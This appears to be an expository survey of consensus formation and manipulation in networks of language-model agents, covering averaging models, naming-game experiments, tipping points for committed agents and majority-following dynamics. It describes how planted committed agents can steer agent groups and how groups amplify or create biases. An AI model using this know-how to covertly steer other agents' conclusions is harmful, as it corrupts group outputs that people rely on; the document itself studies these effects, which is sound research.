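# Consensus manipulation and emergent collective behaviour in networks of interacting learning agents

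## How agents in a network influence one another

Consensus manipulation means steering a group towards an agreement that its members would not have reached on the evidence. It can happen in any group whose members adjust to one another, which now includes groups of programs. Programs that run on large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) work in teams, read each other's messages and settle on joint answers. The pricing programs of competing shops react to one another's prices. In both settings, the group can reach an outcome that no single member chose, which researchers call emergent collective behaviour.

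Much of the theory predates language-model agents. Since the 1970s, the field of opinion dynamics has borrowed from physics to work out how people's many small adjustments to one another add up to agreement or lasting division. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Opinion dynamics*. Language models are unusually convenient subjects for this research because an experimenter can copy an agent a thousand times, rerun the same conversation from a different starting point, and plant a member with secret instructions, all of which is hard to do with people.

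### What changes when an agent learns

An agent is a program that observes, chooses and acts. In most recent experiments it is a language model that reads what other agents have written and replies. A learning agent is one whose later choices depend on its earlier interactions, which can change its context, stored memory, strategy or weights. Suppose one agent books couriers for a shop, and another agent tells it that Courier A loses parcels.

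The warning about Courier A enters the agent's context, the text the model reads while composing an answer, and the agent sends today's parcel with Courier B. The context is lost when the conversation ends, but the agent may also write "avoid A" into its stored memory, a file or database that outlasts the conversation. It may then read the warning again next week, perhaps with no record of who gave it. The agent's strategy, its rule for choosing, can also change so that it tries B first every time. If the developer later trains the model on the shop's booking records, the preference for B passes into the weights, the numbers in the neural network that determine its output. The agent then tends to choose B even without a written instruction.

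How long an influence lasts, and where somebody could remove it, depends on what it changed in the agent. In the ten-step exchanges of *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (2026), language-model agents seemed to affect one another only through the current context, not through any lasting internal state. Stored memory does not quite supply such a state either. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the usual memory designs keep the content of past exchanges, and the model has to work out each time what to conclude from them.

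### Influence weights and DeGroot's averaging model

A network consists of agents and the links between them. A link means that one agent receives another's messages, and an influence weight is a number for how much those messages count. These weights are separate from the weights inside a model. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the messages an agent receives from the influence they have, since an agent may read a message without changing its answer.

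In *Reaching a Consensus*, the statistician Morris DeGroot (1974) described what has become the standard model of such a network. Each agent holds a number, say its estimate of the percentage of boxes in a shipment that arrived damaged. Every round, it replaces that number with a weighted average of the numbers it sees, usually including its own. The influence weights are never negative, and for each agent they add up to 1. In the notation of Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*,

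p(t) = T p(t−1),

where p(t) lists everyone's numbers after round t, and the entry of the table T in row i and column j is the weight that agent i gives to agent j.

Suppose three agents start at 0, 30 and 90, and each gives all three numbers a weight of one third. After one round, each holds (0 + 30 + 90) / 3 = 40. They have reached consensus, the state in which all or nearly all agents hold the same value or make the same choice. If the first two agents instead give the third a weight of one half and split the rest evenly between themselves, while the third keeps equal weights, the group takes longer to agree and converges on about 47. The third agent's starting number now has a weight of 3/7 in the result, up from 1/3.

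Golub and Jackson show how to compute each agent's share in the final agreement from the table T. They also show that a large group of averaging agents, each starting from a noisy estimate, reaches the truth if and only if the most influential agent's share shrinks towards zero as the group grows. If all agents give their whole weight to one of them, they agree on that agent's first estimate, including its error. Agreement by itself is therefore poor evidence of accuracy, even when no agent has bad intent.

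The numbers converge because averaging raises the lowest ones and lowers the highest. The agents are certain to agree if a chain of links leads from every agent to every other and the network does not leave them swapping numbers back and forth forever. They can also agree without such chains, as they do when everyone listens to a single agent. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) stresses that averaging also keeps every opinion within the range in which the group started.

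If the third agent now stays at 90 whatever the others do, it is a committed agent, meaning one that always promotes the same option and never changes. Such agents are also called stubborn agents or zealots. The first two agents still average all three numbers. If their average distance from 90 is d, it becomes 2d/3 after the next round, because two of the three numbers they average are d away on average and the third is 90.

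| Round | First agent | Second agent | Third agent | Average distance of the first two from 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 90 | 75 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 90 | 50 |
| 2 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 90 | 33.3 |
| 3 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 90 | 22.2 |
| 5 | 80.1 | 80.1 | 90 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 88.7 | 88.7 | 90 | 1.3 |

A single committed agent among a hundred, again with equal weights, would get the same result more slowly. The other agents would move 1% of the remaining distance toward its value each round, so halving that distance would take about 69 rounds. Averaging therefore has no tipping point, which is the minimum share of committed agents needed to switch a group. Any share above zero is enough, given time. Two committed agents that disagree make consensus impossible. In a group of three, if one stays at 0 and another at 90, the third settles at 45.

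### How well averaging describes language models

Models differ in whether their agents average one another's opinions. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), groups of DeepSeek V3 agents closely followed DeGroot's averaging rule, while Mistral Large agents fit it worst.

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured individual revisions directly. Eight small open models stated a probability for a claim, read a peer's probability and revised their own. The 73,080 measurements included a control with no peer. Depending on the model, between 22% and 68% of the revisions landed outside the range of the two numbers, which could not happen if the models were averaging them. Part of this is due to the models' tendency to change an answer when asked again. When only the revisions that ran against that tendency are counted,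 the share drops to between 4% and 13% for seven models and to 38% for the smallest.

Dhayalkar then used these measurements to simulate groups of 10,000 agents. When 10% of the agents were committed, the group's average moved by at most 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under DeGroot averaging in a well-mixed group, where an agent weighs its own number and one random neighbour's equally, the same 10% would have moved the average almost four fifths of the way to their own number in the simulation's thirty rounds. The committed agents did prevent agreement, however. For one model, Qwen2.5-3B, the share of runs that reached consensus fell from 90.7% to 16.7%. All eight models are far smaller than commercial ones, so the figures may not apply to those, but commercial models also differ from one another. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) found that averaging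 with some attachment to the starting opinion best described Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas a common drift suited Gemini 3.7 Flash and a push towards the extremes suited Claude Sonnet 5.

An agent's susceptibility is how far it moves towards what its neighbours say. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, measured it by showing an agent one neighbour's opinion, varying that opinion from 0 to 100 and recording how much the agent's answer moved with it. A susceptibility of 0 means that the agent ignores its neighbour, and 1 means that it adopts the neighbour's opinion. The values were 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.18 for GPT-5.5, 0.25 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.28 for Qwen3.7-Max and 0.43 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. They hardly changed when Yang replaced the neighbour with an impersonal number, so it would be wrong to read them as deference.

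For agents that choose between options instead of naming a number, the counterpart is the response function, which gives the probability that an agent picks an option based on how many others it has seen pick it. An agent that has seen seven of ten others choose A might choose A with probability 0.7, which is plain copying, or with probability 0.9, which exaggerates the majority. Researchers usually estimate this function from recorded choices. For instance, in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, Itkin (2026) takes a weighted sum of an agent's current opinion, its first opinion, its neighbours' opinions and a few other quantities, with weights fitted to data, and converts the sum into a probability.

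### Three ways to arrive at the same answer

Ten agents that all give the same answer may have influenced one another, a manipulator may have steered them, or they may have agreed from the start. Their final answers alone don't show which of these happened.

Agents can influence one another without a manipulator, as in ordinary conformity, where they move towards a majority that nobody arranged. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) separates this from sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with its user. In conformity, the peers agree among themselves and need not address the agent. Such influence can still have large effects on a group. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) studies agents whose recommendations feed a popularity signal that later agents see, so early choices, lucky or unlucky, shape later ones. Influence can also be unequal. In *Who Is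 the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed models of different sizes in a task with no correct answer, where no agent was trying to win, and found that the larger model absorbed the opinions of the others. They attribute this to the larger model's stronger tendency to amplify whatever majority it finds in its context.

Many of these groups settle on a convention, such as driving on the left: a shared choice that is useful because others make it too, even though another choice would have worked as well. Conventions leave a group susceptible to influence because no fact about the world makes one option better than the other.

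Agreement from a shared prior needs no influence at all. An agent's prior is the answer it gives before it has heard from anyone else, and copies of one model tend to have the same prior. Yang's test for this is simple: start the same group from several different average opinions and see whether the end depends on the start. In formula,

final average = (1 − κ) × starting average + κ × prior,

where κ (kappa) is 0 if the agents purely average and 1 if the prior decides everything. On how much of the Earth's surface is water, groups of Qwen agents ended near the correct 71% whether they began at 15 or at 90. DeepSeek and Gemini agents ended about where they began. On debatable claims, such as the merits of remote work, all four models that Yang tested averaged, with shifts of at most 1.5 points. On "the Earth is flat", Claude groups that started at about 48 out of 100 fell by 46 points, to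 roughly what a lone Claude agent says.

In that last case the group reached the right answer, but the conversation contributed little to it. When ten agents agree because of one shared prior, their agreement amounts to one opinion rather than ten, and they would agree just as firmly if the prior were wrong.

### Manipulation, and an expert who will not budge

Definitions of manipulation for human targets are based on how it affects the target's reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines it as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. Rational persuasion openly offers facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if they survive scrutiny. Coercion restricts what the person can choose. Deception, which deliberately causes false beliefs, is one form of manipulation. The *International AI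 Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion in much the same way, but treats the two as hard to separate in practice.

It is unclear what it would mean to bypass a software agent's capacity to reason, so a definition of manipulation for networks is better based on things an experimenter can check. Here, manipulation means choosing messages or actions to move a group's outcome regardless of the evidence. Its effect is the difference between the group's outcome and the outcome the same group would have reached without the manipulator. A manipulator can do this without lying, by passing on only the true reports that favour one side.

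The measured effect of a manipulator depends on whether "without the manipulator" means removing it or replacing it with an ordinary agent. In the example with three agents, the committed one brought the others to 90. Had it been absent, they would have met at 15. Had an ordinary agent with the same starting estimate taken its place, all three would have met at 40. The shift is therefore 75 points by the first comparison and 50 by the second, and only the 50 comes from the refusal to move. Attempts at manipulation should also be recorded separately from their effects. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people and found that how often a model used manipulative techniques did not reliably predict how often it succeeded.

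Suppose instead that the third agent is an honest expert. It has opened the boxes and found that 90% are damaged, while the other two agents are guessing. It stays at 90 because their guesses give it no reason to move. The numbers in the table are the same as before, but the result is now a success. If the expert had averaged with the others, the group would have settled on 40 and been wrong. Hegselmann and Krause (2009), in *Deliberative exchange, truth, and cognitive division of labour*, prove that under certain conditions a single member who seeks the truth may lead everyone else to it.

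Averaging models do not distinguish the expert from a manipulator. *Bounded Confidence, Radical Groups, and Charismatic Leaders* (Hegselmann, 2014) uses the same equations for a group of radicals and a single charismatic leader, and nothing in those equations depends on whether the fixed opinion is true. The expert and the manipulator differ in how they respond to evidence, and by this test the expert has great influence but manipulates nobody. If the count had come out at 20%, the expert would have reported 20% and brought the group to that figure, while the manipulator would still have reported 90%.

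Researchers can apply this test in a laboratory by changing the evidence and running the group again, but someone who has only the transcript of one conversation has to check the boxes instead. An expert who counted once, in good faith, and now ignores a recount is harder to classify. Its messages no longer depend on the evidence, but it may only be trying to repeat what it believes is true. Most experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter writes the committed agent's instructions and knows that no evidence will change its messages. A convention involves no evidence to vary, so any agent that pushes one option regardless fits the definition trivially, and the size of the shift matters instead.

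### From one agent to a group

Yang's measurements give reason to doubt that testing agents singly and adding up the results can predict how a group will behave. DeepSeek, the most susceptible of the five models when facing one neighbour's number, hardly moved when it faced a group arguing in prose, and its six-agent groups stayed split. Groups of Claude and GPT-5.5, the two least susceptible models, converged. Small biases also accumulate. A drift of two points per exchange, easy to miss in a single test, adds up to sixty points over thirty rounds. Dhayalkar found that DeGroot's model predicted single steps tolerably well but was wrong about where the group would end up. Itkin found that data on neighbours' opinions improved the prediction of individual choices in all sixteen settings, but how much they helped forecast the group varied with the test conditions. Yang did get a usable forecast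 from single agents by measuring how each responded to a whole group in prose, though there were exceptions among the sixteen models. The open question for the cases is whether testing single agents can show where a group will go, or whether only running the group can.

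## Language-model agents agreeing on a name

The easiest place to ask whether tests on single agents can predict a group is a task that has no right answer and gives each agent only a short history to act on. The naming game is such a task. Its players need a common name for an object, but they meet only in pairs, and nobody tells them how the rest are doing. Luc Steels devised the game in 1995 to study how a population could build a shared vocabulary, and Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues (2006), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, cut it down to a few rules. Every agent keeps a list of names, which starts empty, and each step goes like this:

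1. Chance picks two agents, a speaker and a hearer.
2. The speaker says a random name from its list, or makes one up if the list is empty.
3. If the hearer already has that name, both agents delete all their other names.
4. If the hearer does not have it, the hearer adds it to its list.

Suppose one agent calls the object "blick", and its hearer, who doesn't know the word, stores it. Another agent then calls the object "dax" to the same hearer, which now has two names. The next time a speaker says "blick" to this hearer, the name matches one it has stored, and both agents delete all their other names, including the hearer's "dax". The number of names in the group grows at first. Then matches become common, each removes some competing names, and the group goes rather suddenly from many names to one. The rules treat all names alike, so chance determines which one wins. The survey *Statistical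 physics of social dynamics* (2007) classes this as symmetry breaking, the physicists' term for a system settling into one of several equivalent states.

### Twenty-four agents and ten letters

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had language models play a version of this game. Each group consisted of 24 copies of one model, and the possible names were ten letters of the alphabet. At each step, two randomly paired agents each picked a letter without seeing the other's pick, and then both saw the result. Each agent gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. In place of a list of names, each agent's prompt contained a record of its last five interactions, with both letters, the points and a running score. The letters appeared in a new random order each time, so that a habit of picking the first letter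 listed could not decide the outcome.

The prompt described a two-player game and asked the model, as an observer, to work out one player's next move. It did not mention a group, so it gave an agent a reason only to match its current partner, not to promote wider agreement.

The groups agreed anyway, with all four models that Ashery and colleagues tried. Groups of Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had settled on a common letter by population round 15. (A population round includes more games in a larger group, so each agent plays about equally often per round whatever the group's size.) Llama-2-70b-Chat, the weakest model, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached consensus, in a similar number of population rounds, and so did groups that could choose among all 26 letters.

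Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models might have recognised a textbook coordination game from their training data and reproduced its known outcome. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered that the textbook advice would have failed. When asked about the game, the models mistook it for a two-player game and recommended sticking with the first choice that works. But different pairs first match on different letters, so a group that followed this advice would stay split. Copying the partner after every mismatch would also fail. With only two letters in play, a Q-player and an M-player would swap letters, leaving the number of Qs in the group unchanged. The agents must therefore have used more of their memory than the latest result.

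I find the leakage objection weakest against a different result, which no textbook predicts: some letters won far more often than others.

### A bias that no single agent shows

When agents can choose from the whole alphabet, groups settle on A because individual agents prefer it before interacting. With ten letters that did not include A, however, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-2 agents showed no detectable preference in their first choices, but their groups still favoured particular letters.

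To find the source, Ashery and colleagues reduced the game to two letters, Q and M. All four models initially chose between them almost evenly. For example, a Llama-3.1 agent with an empty memory picked M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials. After one interaction, it kept its letter 99.4% of the time if the letter had matched its partner's, and switched 97.3% of the time if it had not. Averaged over the four possible outcomes of that interaction, its chance of playing M was 48.7%, still statistically indistinguishable from even.

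The lean appears at the third interaction. The table below uses the figures from the 2024 preprint. Each row pairs a history with its mirror image, in which Q and M are swapped.

| First two interactions | Chance of playing M next | Mirror image | Chance of playing Q next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Played M, met Q; then played Q, met M | 84.8% | Played Q, met M; then played M, met Q | 45.1% |
| Played Q, met M; then matched on M | 100% | Played M, met Q; then matched on Q | 99.6% |
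| Matched on Q; then played Q, met M | 93.6% | Matched on M; then played M, met Q | 84.1% |
| Matched on M twice | 99.9% | Matched on Q twice | 98.9% |

M has the higher percentage in all four rows, whereas the two percentages in each row would be equal if the agent treated the letters as interchangeable. The gap is largest when the agent has failed twice. It then switches to M 85% of the time if its last partner played M, but to Q only 45% of the time if its last partner played Q. Over all eight histories, the chance of playing M is 56.3%.

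This lean toward M is small, but it grows because agents now meet M more often, so more of their matches are on M, and they repeat what has matched. Ashery and colleagues call M the strong convention and Q the weak one. A developer who asked a fresh agent to choose between the letters would find nothing wrong, because the agent's prior is neutral. The bias is in its response function, which is how it responds to a mixed record.

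### Larger groups leave less to luck

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) simulated groups far too large to run with live models. With two words and a memory of five interactions, an agent can be in only 1,365 memory states. They recorded each model's probability of choosing either word in every state, then had simulated agents choose words according to those probabilities. The shortcut seems sound. In a check on the model Phi-4 with shorter memories, the 2025 preprint reports a significant difference from the live model in 4 of 64 states at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce.

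In place of letters they used eleven pairs of socially loaded words, such as "man" and "woman", and four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and Qwen's QwQ-32B. Groups of 24 did three different things to the preferences of their members:

- **Amplify.** Single Llama and GPT-4o agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and their groups leaned further.
- **Create.** Between "White" and "African" single agents of both models were neutral, while their groups favoured "African".
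- **Reverse.** Single agents of both models preferred "straight" to "gay", and their groups settled more often on "gay".

The models were shown the words outside any sentence, so these results are weak evidence of what they would write about the people concerned. The results also differ between models. Single agents of all four models had nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", yet QwQ and Phi-4 groups converged on "her" and GPT-4o and Llama groups on "his". When agents in the classical naming game are given a bias, the game only ever amplifies it.

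Group size also affects which word the agents agree on. Three GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" agreed on "African" in 59.9% of the runs that reached consensus. This share rose to 72.0% with ten agents, 98.1% with a hundred, and 100% with a thousand. Llama groups overturned their members' preference for "straight" only when they had at least six members. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents, for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", to about ten thousand, for QwQ choosing between "Black" and "White".

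In a small group a few lucky matches at the start can fill most memories with one word. In a large group the lucky matches on either side roughly cancel, and what remains is the average tendency. Flint and colleagues describe this limit with one equation for each memory state k:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j),

where x_k is the share of agents in state k, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i ends up in state k after meeting an agent in state j. Each interaction takes an agent out of its old state, which is the first term, and puts it into a new one, which is the double sum. Nothing in the equation is random, so the same start always leads to the same end.

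Groups nearly always end in full agreement on one word. For some models and word pairs, only agreement on the strong word is stable. For others, agreement on either word would last, but a group that starts with empty memories always ends up agreeing on the strong one. However, large groups of Llama agents never agreed when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more".

A single agent's behaviour can therefore predict the group's here, provided that all of it is recorded. The first answer alone can give the wrong prediction. Applying the equation to a full table of the agent's answers to every possible history gives the outcome in large groups. Such a table is practical only for a tiny game. A game with ten letters and the same memory would need about ten billion entries, and agents that exchange free text have no usable finite table.

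The result also raises some doubt about whether the agreed name is a "convention". *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that repeated runs under the same conditions should be able to produce different conventions, and above the threshold size they no longer do. Another name would still have served the agents equally well, but they had no way of arriving at it by themselves.

### How many committed agents it takes

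Ashery and colleagues tested whether committed agents could move a group from one letter to another. They filled every agent's memory with matches on one letter, then added agents committed to the other. For most models, they looked for the tipping point, the smallest committed share that brought the group to the new letter within 30 population rounds. They counted the switch as complete when 95% of recent interactions were matches. Below the tipping point the group stayed mixed, and above it the whole group switched.

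The tipping points ranged from 2% of the group, for Llama-3-70B, to 67%, for Llama-2-70b-Chat. The low figure comes from a group of 48 agents with a memory of three interactions, so 2% means a single agent. The high figure means sixteen agents out of 24, which is a majority. Llama-3.1 groups that started on the weak letter drifted to the strong one unaided, so a committed agent promoting the strong letter could at most have sped up the change.

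The strong letter, M, is harder to displace for two reasons, both visible in the table of choices. First, agents stray from it less often. After two matches on M, an agent tries Q about once in a thousand turns, whereas after two matches on Q it tries M about once in ninety. Each stray choice gives the other letter a chance to spread. Second, an agent that has matched on Q and then meets an M-player switches more readily than an agent that has matched on M and then meets a Q-player. Stray choices across the population therefore help committed agents who push M and hinder those who push Q.

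### Why 10% and 25% are both right

Two older figures dominate discussions of committed minorities. The lower one is theoretical. Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, analysed a naming game with two names, A and B, in which a share p of the agents is committed to A and everyone else starts with B. Let a and b be the shares of uncommitted agents that have only A or only B on their lists, and m the share that has both. In a very large group,

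da/dt = −ab + m² + ma + (3/2)pm

db/dt = −ab + m² + mb − pb.

The last term of the second line represents B-agents becoming undecided, with both names, after talking to committed agents. The term mb counteracts this, since an undecided agent that next interacts with a B-agent tends to return to B. But undecided agents say A half the time, and once there are enough of them, they start to convert one another.

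The critical share of committed agents is p ≈ 9.8%. Just below it, about 65% of the group can keep B as their only name, and the time until everyone switches grows exponentially with group size, so a large group keeps the old name practically forever (a metastable state). Above it, the time grows only logarithmically with group size. In DeGroot's averaging, every contact with a committed agent has a lasting effect on the group's average, but here the majority can reverse that effect.

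The 25% figure comes from an experiment with people, reported in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018). The 194 volunteers were in ten online groups of 20 to 30, where random pairs tried to give a pictured face the same name. They earned money when their names matched and lost some when they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, confederates of the experimenters began to push another. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25% to 31%, the new name spread to between 72% and 100%. One group where the new name failed and one where it spread differed by a single confederate.

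Centola and colleagues explain their 25% tipping point with a model in which people choose the name that would have worked best with the partners they remember. Their subjects behaved as if they remembered about twelve. In the model, people switch to a minority's name when it happens to be the majority choice among those partners. If a quarter of all partners use the new name, someone who remembers five will find it in the majority about 10% of the time, and someone who remembers twelve only 1.4% of the time. Longer memories therefore raise the tipping point. Xie and colleagues' agents switch more easily, since hearing a new name twice can be enough. Centola and colleagues warn against treating 25% as universal.

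Language models show this more clearly, because an experimenter can keep the game the same and change only the player. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) did this in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, using the stored choices of the same four models and the same eleven word pairs. The table gives the median share of committed agents needed to displace the established word in groups of 10,000 that pair at random. It leaves out cases where the established word collapsed without committed agents.

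| Model | To overturn the weak word | To overturn the strong word |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.2% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 16.6% |
| Phi-4 | 26.2% | 28.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 23.0% | 43.5% |

The figures differ by a factor of about two hundred, even though the rules, memory length and group size are identical throughout. A threshold measured on GPT-4o would be badly wrong for QwQ, and one measured on Llama in one direction would be useless for the other direction.

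The tipping point also depends on which agents are committed. In a model of human groups, Mistry, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus*, found that committed members who communicate more than average can win with about a tenth of the numbers that randomly chosen ones need. Position has a similar effect. On the most uneven network that Passaro and colleagues tried, where a few agents have many contacts and most have few, the median tipping point was 16% when committed agents were placed at random, 3% when they held the best-connected positions and 35% when they held the worst-connected ones. Reports of a tipping point for a group of agents should state the model, the option, the agents' memory and the positions of the committed agents.

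### Other models, networks and tasks

Ashery's experiment used models from 2023 and 2024 and a prompt that rewarded them for matching. Neither seems necessary for consensus. Minegishi and colleagues ran the game with newer models, including the GPT-5 and Claude 5 families, and a prompt that mentioned no reward and no goal of agreement, and their groups still converged. When all 24 agents were copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 and the names were random five-letter strings, no string was favoured and the winner was random, so the imbalance between Q and M need not appear with every set of names. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), every model that converged did so faster than the classical game, the quickest by a factor of 28. Six committed agents among 24 also overturned a convention completely in 162 interactions, so 25% was enough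 in that run, though a smaller share might have been too.

Random pairing is a more serious restriction, since real agents mostly deal with a fixed set of others. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) gave each of 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents three permanent neighbours and ten letters to choose from. More rival letters survived in centralised and clustered networks than in decentralised ones. A longer memory slowed the decentralised networks but made the centralised ones settle sooner into a split between letters.

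Giving agents fixed neighbours can change which word wins. In simulations by Passaro and colleagues, GPT-4o groups nearly always chose "she" over "he" when any two agents could meet, but mostly chose "he" when each agent had four fixed contacts. For most models, it also took fewer committed agents to overturn a group's choice on networks than under random pairing, so the shares in the table above may overstate the groups' resistance. Llama was again the exception, as its strong words were harder to overturn on networks.

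Richer conversation has been tested less. Flint and colleagues let agents add a short justification to each choice and found that the bias still grew with group size, but they did not establish whether reversals still occur. The largest gap is between arbitrary names and questions that have answers. An agent choosing between Q and M can rely only on what others do, and it loses points each time it fails to match a committed agent. When Dhayalkar's agents judged whether claims were true, a committed tenth of the group could block agreement but barely moved the average. A tipping point from the naming game is therefore a poor guide to how many committed agents it would take to persuade a group to abandon a belief its members can check.

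## Groups that follow the majority and stay where they were pushed

Players of the naming game meet one partner at a time and never learn what the rest of the group is choosing. In *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2026) instead let every agent see everyone else's current choice. The agents chose between two meaningless letters, k and z, and half the group started with each. At every step, one randomly chosen agent read a list of the other agents, each with a random name and its current letter, and replied with the letter it wanted to support. It had no memory of earlier steps and no points to win, and the prompt didn't mention agreement or majorities. The experimenters swapped the letters at random during the run so that a preference for either letter could not decide the outcome.

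The agents tended to follow the majority anyway. To describe how strongly, take A's lead over B as a share of the whole group:

m = (N_A − N_B) / N.

In a group of N agents, N_A currently support A and N_B support B, so the lead runs from −1 (everyone on B) through 0 (an even split) to 1 (everyone on A). For all ten models, from the Claude, GPT and Llama families, the probability that an agent picks A follows the same kind of curve,

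P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The models differ only in β, which De Marzo and his co-authors call the majority force. At β = 0 an agent picks at random. Suppose 60 of 100 agents are on A, so that m = 0.2. An agent with β = 1 then picks A about 60% of the time, which is plain copying, and the lead stays roughly where it is. An agent with β = 3 picks A 77% of the time, and the lead grows.

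### How large a group can get and still agree

A majority force above 1 is enough to turn a small lead into a large one, but unanimity takes more. Even an agent that sees everyone else on A picks B with probability 1/(1 + e^(2β)), which is 1.8% at β = 2. A group of 20 can easily go for a while without such a slip. In a group of 1,000, about 18 agents would be out of line at any moment, and the moment when nobody is practically never comes. The expected number of strays is about N × e^(−2β). Setting it to one gives the majority force that a group of N agents needs:

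β ≈ ½ ln N.

The force that a group needs rises with its size, from 1.7 for 30 agents to 2.2 for 80 and 3.5 for 1,000. (The paper derives the same formula less directly, from the size of the random fluctuations.) The force that the experimenters measured fell as the list of agents got longer. The critical group size is the size at which the two forces are equal. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) gives it as around 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, roughly 80 for GPT-4o and about 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet still agreed at 1,000, the largest size in the experiment, so their limit is unknown.

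Under the formula, a very large group with a majority force of β = 2 never becomes unanimous, but about 98% of its members hold the same letter. The majority dissolves only if β drops below 1. The University of Konstanz's press release, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* (AlphaGalileo), describes groups beyond the limit as splitting into two factions, a sharper division than the formula requires.

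Poor counting alone doesn't explain the weaker models' failures either. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow a majority even in groups of 20, but when asked only which letter appeared most often in nearly balanced lists of 501 letters, it was right 80% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4 Turbo.

### Adding a preference

Letters make good test material because models hardly care about them. In the follow-up, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, replaced them with 100 pairs of opposing positions and ran nine newer models, mostly in groups of 50. Nearly all the pairs come from political and social disputes, such as globalism against nationalism or mandatory against voluntary voting. Six, including tea against coffee, do not. The response curve now needs a second number:

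P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

The bias h is in the same units as the lead m. An agent with h = 0.2 behaves as if A had an extra lead of 0.2, so it is undecided only when B leads by 0.2, with 60% of the group. If the group is evenly split and β = 2, the agent picks A 69% of the time. This bias is close to the prior described in earlier sections, but the two can differ because h is measured while agents read a list of others' opinions. For the three models that De Marzo and colleagues tested at several group sizes, h tended to shrink as the list grew.

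The same equation describes the Curie-Weiss model, a textbook account of how a magnet forms. Each atom acts as a tiny magnet that points up or down and tends to align with the average of all the others. Here β is the inverse of temperature, since heat makes each atom less likely to align with the rest, and h is an external magnetic field. Physicists have long known how this system behaves in the long run, and their results also apply to agents that follow the same curve.

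### When a majority can outlast the group's own bias

At each step a randomly chosen agent drops its opinion and draws a new one from P(m). On average this pulls m towards tanh[β(m + h)], so the group comes to rest where

m = tanh[β(m + h)].

If the bias favours A, so that h is positive, a majority for A is always a resting point. A majority for B may also be one if the agents' tendency to follow the majority outweighs their bias.

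Plotting both sides of the equation as functions of m shows the limit. The left side is a straight line, the right side is an S-curve, and the resting points are where they cross. With a strong enough majority force and a small bias, they cross three times: at a majority for A, at a majority for B, and at an unstable point in between, from which the group moves towards one majority or the other. As the bias grows, the crossing at B and the unstable one move towards each other. At the limit they meet, where the curve just touches the line, and with any larger bias both disappear.

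Where the curve touches the line, the two have the same slope. The slope of the line is 1. The slope of the curve is β(1 − tanh²[β(m + h)]), and since tanh[β(m + h)] equals m at that point, this is β(1 − m²). Hence β(1 − m²) = 1, and the size of the lead there is

m_s = √(1 − 1/β).

Putting m = −m_s back into the resting-point equation and solving for h gives the largest bias that a contrary majority can withstand:

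h_c = m_s − artanh(m_s)/β,

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. If β is above 1 and the bias is smaller than h_c in either direction, a majority against the bias keeps itself going. Such a state is metastable, like an established name that faces too few committed agents: a lucky run of choices will eventually end it, but in a large group the wait is practically endless.

For β = 2, m_s = √½ ≈ 0.71 and artanh(m_s) ≈ 0.88, so h_c ≈ 0.71 − 0.44 = 0.27. A group with a bias of 0.2 towards A can therefore settle with either 99% of its members on A or 94% on B. The unstable point is at about 71% on B, so if 30 of 50 agents start on B, the group will most likely drift to A, and if 40 do, it will most likely stay with B. With a bias of 0.3, which is above h_c, the group ends on A from any start.

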